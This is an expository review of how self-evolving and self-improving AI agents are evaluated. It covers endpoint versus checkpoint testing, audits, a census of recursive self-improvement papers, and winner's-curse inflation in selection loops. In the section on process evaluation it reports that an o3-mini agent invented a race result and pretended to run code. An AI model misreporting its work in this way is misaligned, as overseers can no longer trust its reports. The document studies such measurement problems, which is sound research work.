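# Process-level and endpoint evaluation of self-evolving agents

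## What a self-evolving agent is and what can be measured about it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or searching the web, and using the results to choose its next step. Most agents carry nothing over from one task to the next. A self-evolving agent uses its own experience to make lasting changes to itself that affect what it does on later tasks. It may write notes to a memory, save a procedure for reuse, rewrite its instructions or source code, or retrain its language model. The field is young, and much of its literature consists of preprints from 2025 and 2026.

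Researchers usually judge a self-evolving agent as they would any other, by running the final version on a set of tasks and counting how many it solves. This is called endpoint evaluation. Process-level evaluation examines how and why the agent changes over successive updates.

### One loop, step by step

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own source code in repeated rounds. The first version had a language model with frozen weights (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. Its tasks came from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which the agent must edit a code repository to fix a real software issue.

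1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours versions with high scores and few offspring, though every version keeps some chance.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one feature to add to itself.
3. The parent then receives that proposal as a coding task and writes the feature into its own codebase, which yields a new agent.
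4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, enough to show whether it can still edit code at all. If it can, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140.
5. The program archives the new agent if it compiles and can still edit code, and otherwise discards it.

After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best version solved 50.0% of its tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first version. One addition was an editing tool that could show part of a file and replace a single string, while the original tool handled only whole files. Another made the agent attempt a task several times and had a model choose among the results.

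The rule in the last step is lenient. It keeps a version that scores worse than its parent in the archive as long as that version works. Two ancestors of the best final agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents, so a rule that rejected every such version would have cut off this lineage. Many loops are stricter. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a general cycle of diagnosing failures, proposing edits, validating them and deploying the result. Its validation gate admits a candidate only if the edited code actually runs and the candidate does no worse than the starting version on a separate set of tasks.

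Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey, put the loop into symbols. Let Aₜ be the agent at round t. Running it on a task yields three things: the software it produces (zₜ), the record of its actions (τₜ) and the feedback on them (fₜ). An update mechanism U then proposes a changed agent:

A′ = U(Aₜ, τₜ, fₜ)

If the loop accepts the proposal, the next agent, Aₜ₊₁, is A′; otherwise it remains Aₜ. The update formula does not include the software zₜ. A patch that passes its tests shows that this task is done, but not whether A′ is better than Aₜ. Zhou and colleagues point out that a successful attempt may produce a lesson that is too general, and that a failed one may contain a useful diagnosis.

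U is the improver, the procedure that proposes changes to the agent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent does most of this work itself, so an edit to its coding tools also changes the improver. The agent does not change the researchers' procedures for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

### What can change

Persistent state is whatever the agent carries from one task to the next. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sorts it into models, context, tools and architecture. The table below divides it slightly more finely, and most of its examples come from the survey.

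| Kind of state | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Facts and lessons that the agent looks up later | Mem0 extracts facts from a dialogue, then adds, merges or deletes entries |
| Skills and tools | Procedures or code that the agent can call | Voyager, which plays Minecraft, builds a growing library of working programs |
| Prompts | Standing instructions to the model | Promptbreeder maintains a population of prompts and searches it for better ones |
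| Harness | The program around the model that runs its tools, memory and control flow | The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own editing tool and workflow |
| Weights | The parameters of the model | The Self-Challenging Agent invents tasks and trains on its own successful solutions |

Zhou and colleagues order such targets by depth. A change to control flow or weights can affect far more decisions than an edited memory, and it is harder to reverse or to connect with a particular result. For example, nobody can remove one lesson from a retrained model as cleanly as they can delete a bad note from a memory.

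The harness is the least familiar entry, but it strongly affects how an agent behaves, even though it is outside the model. According to Shah and Kathrotia, when the same model runs in different commercial harnesses, its typical failures, such as quitting before it has tested its work or repeating a failed command, depend on the design of the harness rather than the model family. The number of tokens used per solved task can differ tenfold. An agent with frozen weights can therefore still change a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues put a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into their first and best agents, the first solved 19.0% of the tasks and the best solved 59.5%, so the gain came from the agent's code.

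Some loops can also change the improver, or the evaluator that decides what counts as success. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calls the first a structural change and the second a criterion change, and warns that an improver that can be edited does not necessarily get better. A criterion change makes scores hard to compare over time, because those before and after it measure different things.

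### Lasting changes and retries

An agent that revises its patch after a failed test and then passes has corrected its answer without changing itself. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to trace the field's history, from early methods that used feedback to refine behaviour within a task or over repeated attempts at it, to later ones that store something for other tasks.

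The surveys disagree about what counts as a self-evolving agent. Zhou and colleagues exclude AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, because it improves the programs it writes and not the agent that writes them. Gao and colleagues include it. They also have a category for adaptation during a task ("intra-test-time", as opposed to "inter-test-time" adaptation between tasks). One method in this category makes a small update to the model's weights for a hard test item and then resets them, which fits poorly with their own requirement that an update have a persistent effect on the agent's behaviour. For measurement, persistence has to be the criterion, because a change that disappears when the task ends can't be tested afterwards.

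The agent must also use the stored change in later work, because a note it never retrieves has no effect. Zhou and colleagues require this, and they also require that using the change improve performance. Gao and colleagues require only that improvement be the objective. The weaker condition is better here because, if the definition required improvement, a loop that made its agent worse would not count as a self-evolving agent, and an evaluation of self-evolving agents could never report a failure.

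### Endpoints, checkpoints and audits

*Sports Agent* (2026) reports scores for 30 successive versions of a deployed data-analysis agent's harness on one fixed test set. The score rose from 78.2 for the first version to 89.0 for the last, and an endpoint evaluation would have recorded only that 10.8-point gain. The full series peaks at 89.5 at version 19, with local declines along the way, which the paper attributes to updates that fixed one kind of failure but hurt other tasks. The half-point drop between version 19 and version 30 may well be noise, but the last eleven rounds of updates brought no visible gain on that test, which the final score alone could not have shown.

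Each of those versions is a checkpoint, a frozen copy of the agent's persistent state after a given update. Because a self-evolving agent may learn from a test, Lin and colleagues give it read-only copies of its memories and skills when they test it on held-out tasks, so that nothing from the test carries over into the run. They save these copies at six points in the run, once before any update and once after each of five opportunities to update. The base model and its tools stay fixed, so differences between checkpoints come from the stored state or from chance.

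It also matters which score the evaluator plots. Every loop needs some number or verdict to decide what to keep or build on, and this is the development score. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) gives an explicit one. Leaving aside a penalty for timeouts, the utility of an agent is

U = 0.5 × (benchmark score) + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

with cost and time per problem capped at $10 and 300 seconds. (This U is a score, not the update mechanism above.) The loop uses it only to pick which agent to build on next. Suppose one version solves 60% of problems at $2 and 90 seconds each: its utility is 0.675. A version that solves 50% at $1 and 30 seconds gets 0.70 and wins. That may be a sensible preference, but a rising curve of this score would not by itself mean that the agent solves more problems.

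An audit is a measurement that did not influence the loop's choices. Chen and colleagues require that the loop has never used the audit tasks to select changes, checkpoints or settings, and that the grader does not share the systematic errors of the judge that guided the loop. New tasks graded by that same judge meet only the first requirement.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20.0% to 50.0% is a gain in development score, because the search used the same benchmark results to choose parents. Zhang and colleagues also ran their loop on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. On the small subset used in the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, which includes that subset, the first agent scored 14.2% and the best scored 30.7%. For their cleanest audit, they took the agent evolved on SWE-bench and tested it on Polyglot, which had played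 no part in its evolution. It scored 28.9%, about double the starting agent's 14.2%. The improvement was therefore real, but its size depended a good deal on which tasks were used to measure it. It is still a result about the final agent, which Chen and colleagues call a "product claim", rather than a claim about the loop.

### Two meanings of "process"

In research on agents, "process evaluation" also means evaluating the steps of a single task attempt. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, propose that benchmarks include a compliance checklist as well as the right answer. One of their tasks asks for the total points scored by Formula 1 drivers over the age of 28 in the race after the one where Kimi Räikkönen told his team to leave him alone. The checklist has twelve items, such as whether the agent looked up the race calendar and whether it used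 a code interpreter for the final sum. A language model reads the whole record of the attempt and answers yes or no to each item.

The same agent framework was run with three different models. With GPT-4.1, the agent found the right answer but scored 84 out of 100 for compliance because it did the sum without the required tool. With GPT-4.1-mini, it scored 97 but got the answer wrong because of an error about which drivers counted. With o3-mini, it skipped the calendar, invented the next race, pretended to run code and scored 25. An agent's compliance score evidently need not match the correctness of its answer, though a sample of 20 tasks is too small to measure reliably how often the two differ.

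Each of these agents was the same after the task as before it, so its "process" is a sequence of actions by one fixed agent. In the evaluation of self-evolving agents, the word refers to a sequence of agents, A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, and the updates that connect them. The "process rewards" that some training methods give to each step of a solution use the first meaning. An evaluator could combine the two by running the compliance checklist at every checkpoint, which would show whether an agent that solves more tasks over time has also begun to skip steps.

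### Why benchmarks that reset the agent miss its evolution

Most agent benchmarks restore the agent to its initial state before every task. This is good practice for a fixed agent because it keeps the tasks independent and their order irrelevant, but for a self-evolving agent it erases the changes under study. Let Y(m, q) be the score on task q of an agent with persistent state m. With a reset before each task, every score is a Y(m₀, q), so the average describes only the initial state m₀. Measuring the agent's gain after ten tasks, Y(m₁₀, q) − Y(m₀, q), also requires a score from m₁₀, and measuring any subsequent loss requires scores from two later states.

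*EvoLink-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on streams of interdependent tasks, runs agents under three conditions. "Reset" wipes the workspace and the agent's state before each turn and switches off its updates. "Frozen" keeps the state but switches off the updates, and "Evolving" keeps the state and lets the agent update it. An ordinary benchmark corresponds to Reset alone. Measuring the effect of the updates requires comparing Evolving with Frozen.

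An evaluation can reset the agent to a fixed state before every test and still measure its evolution, provided that state is the current checkpoint rather than the agent's starting point, as in Lin and colleagues' tests. Researchers can also study evolution with a conventional benchmark by running it on every version of the agent and keeping the results in order, as Zhang and colleagues did with SWE-bench.

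The survey by Gao and colleagues classifies evaluation methods by how much time they cover. Static assessment measures the agent's performance at one moment and is useful for setting baselines and comparing designs. Short-horizon adaptive assessment follows the agent over a limited number of attempts or closely related tasks, for instance by plotting success against the number of iterations. It can show that an agent learns quickly, but not whether the learning lasts, because it is too brief and the survey's recommended protocol wipes all updates after each episode. Long-horizon or lifelong assessment keeps the agent's full state across a long and varied sequence of tasks. LifelongAgentBench, for example, has 1,396 tasks involving databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs, ordered so that later tasks can draw on skills from earlier ones.

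The survey sets five goals across this scale: adaptivity (improvement with experience on tasks of the same kind), retention, generalisation to new domains, efficiency and safety. A static test can measure most of them for a single version of an agent, but retention requires comparing an earlier version with a later one. Gao and colleagues find that existing benchmarks cover retention least well of the five. Only four of the 34 benchmarks in their catalogue have a long horizon.

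That count is out of date. Lin and colleagues compare seven newer benchmarks, including their own, and six of them present tasks as an ordered stream. They judge that only two of the seven fully test whether an ability survives later learning, though they made the comparison to show what their own benchmark adds. Keeping the agent's state is not enough either. For long-horizon studies, Gao and colleagues ask for saved checkpoints, replayable records and scheduled tests of earlier abilities. Their worked example is EvoAgent, a Minecraft agent that keeps its state across 67 tasks. Its paper reports higher success than the baselines but publishes no checkpoints and no measure of forgetting.

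## Which claims a final score can support

This table gives invented results for two self-evolving agents that begin with the same score. An evaluator tests both on the same 100 tasks, 20 of which involve spreadsheets, at the start and after each of five updates. Neither agent uses these tasks to choose its changes.

| Tasks solved | Start | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Update 4 | Update 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
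| Steady agent, all 100 tasks | 40 | 44 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 60 |
| Uneven agent, all 100 tasks | 40 | 58 | 71 | 66 | 57 | 60 |
| Steady agent, 20 spreadsheet tasks | 16 | 16 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Uneven agent, 20 spreadsheet tasks | 16 | 15 | 13 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

An endpoint evaluation would rate the two agents as equal, since both rose from 40% to 60%. It would show that each final agent solves 20 more of these tasks than its first version did, but not that the uneven agent peaked at 71% and then declined, or that it can hardly handle spreadsheets any more. Averaging hides the spreadsheet loss, which the evaluator could reveal by reporting each kind of task separately at the start and the end. Finding the peak requires testing the versions in between.

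Agents with similar total scores can solve different items. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) compares pairs of methods for revising an agent's written skill. It measures their overlap by dividing the number of items that both solve by the number that at least one solves. On OfficeQA with Qwen3.5-4B, the two total scores were relatively close, but the overlap was only 0.50. On SearchQA with GPT-5.5, the overlap was 0.96, even though the two methods had revised the skill along different paths.

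### Five claims and the evidence for each

Whether a final score can support a paper's claim depends on which claim the paper makes. Chen and colleagues distinguish five claims that papers on self-improving systems make. One is about the final agent, and the other four are about the process that produced it.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
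| Better product | The final agent outperforms the first | An audit of both, with the same test budget | A higher development score; a count of accepted changes |
| Accumulation | Performance rises over successive rounds | Audits at several rounds on one fixed set of tasks | Development scores for each round; a single audit at the end |
| Repeatability | The loop produces gains when it runs again from the same start | Audits of two or more full runs, with the spread between them | Repeated tests of one final agent |
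| Better improver | A later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | A swap test: both improvers work on the same starting agent with the same budget | A better final agent; an improver that can edit itself |
| Compounding | The improver's gains themselves grow | Repeated swap tests over a stated period, with the total cost | Accelerating development scores; a few good rounds |

To support even the product claim, a final score must come from an audit. Picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates a development score even when no version is truly better. A grader that makes the same errors as the loop's own judge can also inflate the result, even on fresh tasks.

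To show that improvements accumulate, an evaluator also needs scores from intermediate versions. *RSI-Env* (2026), which describes an environment for self-improving agents, gives an example in which the first version of an agent scored 82.0% on SimpleQA. The agent reached 85.0% after revising its harness, then 88.0% after building 48 training examples and retraining its model on them. The 85.0% score shows that both steps contributed, which the first and last scores alone could not show. This is only one sequence of two steps, and *RSI-Env* warns that gains on a target benchmark can come with losses elsewhere.

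Researchers often plot the best score so far, which cannot fall even when later candidates do worse. *VISTA* (2026) describes robot agents that revise themselves in rounds. On one task, a candidate reached 87.5% success in the first round and several later candidates did worse, but the loop kept the first-round candidate, so the plotted line stayed level. A best-so-far curve can still show when the gains arrived. The leaderboard of *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents revise the code that controls a simulated character, robot or vehicle, reduces each run to one selected checkpoint. Curves reconstructed afterwards showed sudden jumps in some environments and gradual gains in others. In several robotics and driving tasks, the score improved only after the agent had spent much of its budget.

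The audit must also measure the ability the authors claim. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) follows successive versions of a self-modifying agent that plays a game. Between two of them, the composite score rose from 347.0 to 357.8 while wins against one opponent fell from 19 to 9. A count of accepted changes is weak evidence. The agent kept the last update in the lineage, for example, but its score stayed the same, and when the researchers replayed 7,234 game positions, it chose a different move in only one.

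Rerunning the loop shows whether the method is repeatable, meaning that it would produce a similar agent again. Testing one final agent many times shows only how noisy that agent's score is. Chen and colleagues ask authors to state which quantity they want to estimate, such as the average gain or the probability of any gain. The choice matters because if half of all runs gained 20 points and the other half lost 5, the average gain would be 7.5 points, but a single run would have an even chance of making the agent worse.

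*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) makes the same distinctions for robots: benchmarks measure the system, before-and-after comparisons measure the updates it kept, and a claim about the improver needs an experiment that starts both versions of it from the same learner. The paper also cautions against treating a final score divided by the number of iterations as a rate of improvement. That calculation gives both invented agents a gain of four points per update, although the uneven one scored lower after two of its five updates.

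Compounding is the most demanding of the five claims. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts a recursive gain when a system helps to build a successor that needs less work to make a similar next improvement, or that improves more with the same resources. Its criterion for recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a whole sequence of systems. Accelerating progress over calendar time is not enough, because progress can speed up even as each step becomes harder, for instance when more contributors work in parallel. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen et al., 2026) concludes that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later updates, but it finds no study that establishes reliably accelerating self-improvement.

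### Why the claims do not form a ladder

Chen and colleagues describe the five claims as distinct rather than nested. Most of them can be true without the others, so evidence for a harder claim does not necessarily support the easier ones. Some claims are linked, however. If audited scores rise at every round, the final agent must be better than the first, and compounding presupposes that the improver has got better.

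If a loop finds one good change in its first round and then keeps changing without improving further, and this happens on every run, its gain is repeatable but does not accumulate. Another loop's gains might accumulate throughout its only run because of a lucky early edit that no rerun would reproduce. A loop with a fixed improver can produce a better product, with gains that both accumulate and repeat, and Chen and colleagues note that many useful systems work this way.

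An improver can also get better during a run in which the agent's score rises only slightly. Raising an agent from 96% to 97% may take more skill than raising it from 40% to 60%, so gains can shrink near the top of a benchmark even as the improver gets better. Conversely, an unchanged improver can make larger gains if the agent reaches a state that is easier to improve. The scores from one run are not enough to tell whether a change in gains comes from the improver or from the agent's state, because the two change together.

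### What published studies report

Chen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract, to find out how often authors supply the evidence for their claims. The term refers to systems whose improvements help them make further improvements. The search covered submissions up to 17 October 2026 and returned 173 records, of which 106 had appeared since the start of September.

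The census included a paper if it ran a loop that retained changes, evaluated the result and claimed an improvement, whether or not the loop worked. It excluded surveys, position papers, pure theory and benchmarks with no improving system of their own. That left 114 studies. Ninety describe their own loop or system as recursive self-improvement, while the other 24 mention it only as motivation. The main results concern the 90. For each study, the census records 30 items, such as whether the final test reused tasks from the search, with pointers to the supporting passages.

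| Claim | Studies counted | Evidence closest to what the claim needs | Related but weaker evidence also counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better product | All 90 | 54 (60%) evaluate on tasks unused for any selection | 81 (90%) evaluate on more than the development tasks |
| Accumulation | 45 that claim it | 27 (60%) audit several rounds or checkpoints | 31 (69%) audit several rounds or several reruns |
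| Repeatability | All 90 | 20 (22%) audit two or more full reruns | 23 (26%) report two or more runs |
| Better improver | 26 that claim it | 4 (15%) compare earlier and later improvers from identical starts at a matched budget | 23 (88%) report some comparison involving the improver |

The census did not measure evidence for compounding.

The product row shows that a final score in this literature is often not a full audit. Twenty-seven studies account for the difference between 90% and 60%. Fourteen of them also used the test tasks for selection, for example to choose a checkpoint. Five held out only part of the headline result, and eight did not state how the test related to the loop. Of the 45 studies that claim accumulation, 14 report neither audits across rounds nor audited reruns.

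Most authors who claim a better improver run a comparison, and 22 of the 23 comparisons favour the proposed process, but only four of the 23 isolate the improver's contribution. Seven compared a run in which the improver could change with one in which it stayed fixed, which tests whether allowing change helps over a whole run. Nine used other designs, such as freezing the evaluator or comparing with a different method. The other three started both improvers from the same agent but did not state that the budgets matched. More experiments with these designs would still not isolate the improver's contribution.

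The 22% figure covers all 90 studies, including those that never claim repeatability, so it is not a rate of unsupported claims. Still, most of these papers offer a method for others to use, and anyone who plans to run the loop on their own agent needs to know how it usually turns out. Of the 90 studies, 66 report a single run or do not state the number of runs.

Cost is a large part of the reason. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compares two agents as improvers, with three 50-step runs per agent, and reports an inconclusive result. It calls stronger conclusions "prohibitively costly" because they would take more runs and an external evaluation of every final agent. Hardware studies of physical robots have a related problem. The review *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that they differ in how they report independent runs and costs, and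 calls for a shared minimum standard.

### How far to trust the census

A language model did the first pass of coding for the census. To check it, a human coder who had not seen the model's codes coded a random sample of 30 studies. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 cells (30 studies with 30 items each). A third reader settled these disagreements without knowing whose codes were whose, and sided with the human in 174 cases. The model's codes therefore matched the adjudicated codes on 81% of the cells.

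One sampled study later proved ineligible, leaving 29, of which 22 describe their own loop as recursive self-improvement. Among these 22, 45% evaluate on tasks not used for selection and 14% audit two or more reruns. Both rates are lower than in the full census (60% and 22%), but the gap between them remains. The sample is small, and the 14% represents only three papers.

The errors also seem to inflate the share of studies credited with tests on tasks unused for selection. That share is 41% in the full sample of 29, based on the adjudicated codes, and 64% among the other 85 eligible studies, where no human checked most of the codes. The census figure of 60% is therefore probably too high. The figure for reruns is more reliable because it depends less on judgment. The model and the human agreed on reruns for 97% of the sampled studies, but on the independence of the test tasks for only 67%.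 For the improver comparisons, a separate coder coded every relevant paper without seeing the earlier codes. Chen and colleagues adopted this coder's codes and then applied a stricter rule about identical starts.

A search for a phrase also misses work that uses other words. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, is not among the 173 records. As a check, Chen and colleagues coded 20 established works that Wen and colleagues had picked as representative, 18 of which were not in the search results. Nine of the 20 evaluate on tasks unused for selection, and five audit two or more reruns. Eight claim a better improver, but only one compares earlier and later improvers from identical starts. The pattern evidently extends beyond papers that use the phrase, though a hand-picked set of 20 cannot give a rate for the whole field. All of these counts also miss experiments that authors ran but did not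 report.

### When a final score is enough

Authors who claim only that the product improved need evidence only about the product. Under Chen and colleagues' reporting standard, they should compare the final agent with the first on tasks not used for selection, and explain how the grader relates to the judge inside the loop. The standard adds checks when authors attribute the gain to the loop, pick the winner from many candidates or use a model to grade the audit. In 36 of the 90 studies, the strongest claim is a better product, so a sound endpoint evaluation would be enough for them.

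The same goes for many users. A company that wants to freeze an agent and deploy it needs to know how the frozen version performs on the company's kinds of task and what it costs to run. It has little reason to care how the agent reached its present form. The uneven agent's fall from 71 to 60 will not affect its work after deployment. If much of that work involves spreadsheets, the uneven agent is a bad choice, and an endpoint test on suitable tasks would show that without a record of the path.

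Even a system that keeps learning can fit this approach if its operators treat each release as a new product. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service agent whose loop reviews past work, traces errors and trains the model automatically. A new version goes into production only after it passes evaluation and deployment gates.

A smooth path is not valuable in itself either. The lineage that produced the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent included declines, so a metric that penalised every decline would have marked it down. *SEAGym* (2026), an evaluation environment for self-evolving agents, bases its primary scores on measured cost and verified task results, including held-out tests, and treats process diagnostics as secondary. One such diagnostic is whether the record of an agent's attempts supports the update that followed. A person or a language model may make that judgement, which is a reason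 to trust a passed test more. But evaluators can also run tests at every checkpoint, not only on the final agent.

The case for relying on a final score weakens when the agent keeps changing after the test. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if a process also revises its own evaluators or update rules, the evidence for accepting one generation may not be valid for the next. Smaller changes can also make a result out of date. In *Third Eye*, Dutta, Padala and colleagues (2026) had small language models correct their own failed answers to maths or coding problems and then train on the corrections that passed a check. Each run produced three candidate updates from the same parent model. The researchers chose the best candidate on one set of questions, scored it on another, and then updated every candidate once more in the same way.

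In 32 runs with two of the models, average accuracy after the chosen update was 0.02 percentage points above the unchanged parent's. After one more update, it was 1.76 points below the parent's. The 95% interval for the drop between the two tests is 0.68 to 2.88 points. Most of the drop came from Llama-3.2-3B, while Qwen3-4B's accuracy hardly changed. Selection partly explains why the first update seemed harmless, since the average candidate had already lost 0.69 points before the second update.

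Dutta and colleagues could not establish why the second update did harm, and their further tests did not rule out that the training recipe does damage each time. They do not dismiss immediate evaluation, which detected losses of about 3.4 points from the first update in two other models, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. The next update lowered their scores by a further 4.3 and 2.5 points, respectively.

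## Gains that come from picking the best of many noisy scores

Any score on a finite set of tasks is partly luck, so a loop that keeps the highest-scoring of several versions tends to keep one that was lucky on those tasks. The winning score therefore overstates that version's ability, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

### A loop whose proposals are all worthless

Chen and colleagues calculate how much progress a loop would appear to make if the agent never improved. Suppose an agent's true success rate on a certain kind of task is 50%. A loop scores it on 100 development tasks, then scores 99 modified versions one after another, keeping each version that beats the best score so far. None of the modifications changes the true success rate, and each version's score is independent of the others.

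The standard error of one score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Because all the versions are equally good, each of the first i scores is equally likely to be the highest of them. The i-th score therefore sets a new record with probability 1/i. The original agent has the first score, so the expected number of accepted changes is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

This ignores ties, which would lower the number slightly. The loop ends with the version that has the highest of 100 scores. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected reported gain is 2.51 × 5, or about 12.5 points. The log would show an agent that climbed from 50% to about 62.5% through four successful changes, but its average gain on new tasks would be zero.

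Longer searches inflate the result further, but slowly. With 1,000 proposals, the loop would accept about 6.5 changes and report a gain of about 16 points. Quadrupling the number of tasks would halve the false gain. For a given number of scored candidates, the number of rounds makes no difference.

Chen and colleagues offer this result as a reference point, not a bound, because real loops break its assumptions. All versions face the same tasks, so their errors are correlated. If the 100 tasks happen to be easy, the original agent benefits as much as its successors. With perfectly correlated errors, versions that are no better than the original would all tie with it, and the loop would accept none of them. A small edit that leaves most answers unchanged comes close to this case.

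Real proposals also depend on earlier results. An improver that reads the agent's failures on the development tasks can write changes that help only on those tasks, which adds to the inflation. Some proposals do improve the agent. To measure the false gain of a particular loop, researchers can run it with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot work. Only 17 of the 90 studies in the census report such a control.

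### Inflation in loops that rewrite instructions

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in small language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each of 20 generations, the model saw its current instruction and four failures, and wrote four new versions. The loop scored them on the same selection set each time and kept the best if it beat the current instruction. The researchers scored the result on 600 held-out items. The three tasks were classifying questions (TREC), classifying messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K).

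The hypotheses and design of the main study were fixed in writing before it began. The study covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs for each setting. When the selection set had 16 items, the final score on that set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points.

The table shows what loops with 16 selection items reported and what they achieved. It includes GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser.

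| Loop | Task | Reported gain (points) | Held-out gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, from a one-sentence instruction | Banking77 | 12.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, from an already good instruction | TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, from an already good instruction | Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| GEPA, from a basic program | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, from a basic program | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
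| GEPA, from its own best program | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 |

Three of these loops behaved much like the worthless one. The GEPA rows concern the validation scores that the optimiser uses to choose a program. The GEPA paper reports accuracy on separate test sets, so the table does not cast doubt on its published gains.

These experiments produced few improvements to select from. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the setting, and later rewrites made it worse on average.

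### Lucky incumbents and stricter acceptance rules

When the loop reuses its tasks, a lucky score also makes the current version harder to replace. In the worked example, the current version has a score of 62.5% but a true success rate of 50%. A better version with a true rate of 55% would have to score 1.5 standard errors above that rate to win, which happens about 7% of the time. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It also blocks harmful changes, since a version with a true rate of 45% would have almost no chance of winning.

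Their data fit this account but do not prove it. With 16 items, the measured gain from changes accepted against a previously selected instruction was 5.2 points too high, while their model predicts an excess of 9.7 points for fresh items. However, later candidates may share some of the luck of the previously selected instruction, and the experiment did not separate the two influences. In the one setting where the researchers drew a new selection set every generation, the final held-out gain did not rise, but they made only three runs in that setting.

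An obvious response is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. Hu and Tang tried three such rules, and none beat simple acceptance over whole runs:

- A significance test at the 5% level cost 7.4 and 12.3 points of held-out gain on TREC for the smaller and larger model, which was most of the gain available.
- A Bayesian rule discounted each measured gain according to how proposals had performed in a pilot run. With 16 items, it ended 2.1 points below simple acceptance on average (95% interval: 4.3 below to 0.1 above).
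- Choosing the best candidate on half of the items and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below, a difference that could be chance.

With so few items, a rule strict enough to exclude changes that scored well by luck also excludes most of the good ones. The rules did make better decisions on fresh items when each decision was considered on its own, mainly because they accepted changes less often.

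### The smallest improvement that selection can detect

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) call this limit the resolution of an evaluation, meaning the smallest true improvement that it can reliably distinguish from noise. They hypothesize that agents with frozen weights stop improving because loops cannot identify the good proposals, not because good proposals are missing. They tested seven methods for evolving prompts, skills, memories or harnesses, with six models and four benchmarks, in 1,030 independent runs.

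A comparison between methods has to allow for noise in a single agent's score, with standard deviation σ, and for differences in quality between agents from separate runs, with standard deviation τ. To detect a true difference of Δ points between two methods with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs this many runs of each:

N ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / Δ)² × (τ² + σ²)

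On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the two sources together give a typical standard deviation of about 4.1 points. Across nine papers on agent evolution, the median reported lead over the strongest competitor is 3.4 points. Detecting that lead takes 23 runs per method (2 × (2.80/3.4)² × 4.1²). With one run each, the smallest detectable difference is about 16 points. None of the 171 results that Zeng and colleagues collected from these papers came with an estimate of variance, and only six were averages over several runs.

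They then examined selection inside the loop. A model wrote 100 skills, and several selectors chose between them after seeing one or two attempts per task on 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. They ran further attempts to establish which skills were better. Choosing by a single task score picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. Language models that read the full record of each attempt did no better.

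The researchers rescored every version from 16 whole runs of two methods on Terminal-Bench, eight times each, on the same validation tasks. The loops had recorded average gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points, depending on the method and model. On rescoring, the average changes ranged from a 0.4-point gain to a 3.2-point loss.

The evidence that good proposals were available is weaker. In a second pool of 100 skills, the best skill for each task had an estimated success rate of 61.8%, compared with 49.2% for the average skill. But taking the best of 100 noisy estimates would have given 58.4% even if all the skills were equally good, so only 3.4 points of the difference are real. Zeng and colleagues also point to one skill that succeeded in 57.5% of its attempts across all ten tasks, about 8 points above the average. But this was the highest of 100 noisy scores, each based on 160 attempts, and chance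 alone could give the luckiest of 100 equally good skills a lead of about that size.

Loops on this benchmark failed to identify improvements, but the available improvements were also small. Better proposals would help as much as better measurement. The hypothesis is better supported as a claim about what loops can detect than as a claim that proposals are good enough. The candidate experiments were also limited to Terminal-Bench.

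### Large gains that one sentence reproduces

Some published gains are far too large to be noise. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest ones on twelve benchmarks, using three models. They read the evolved prompts and skills, picked the one instruction that seemed most responsible for each gain, and added only that instruction to the original agent. Across 27 model-benchmark pairs with gains above 3 points, the single added sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

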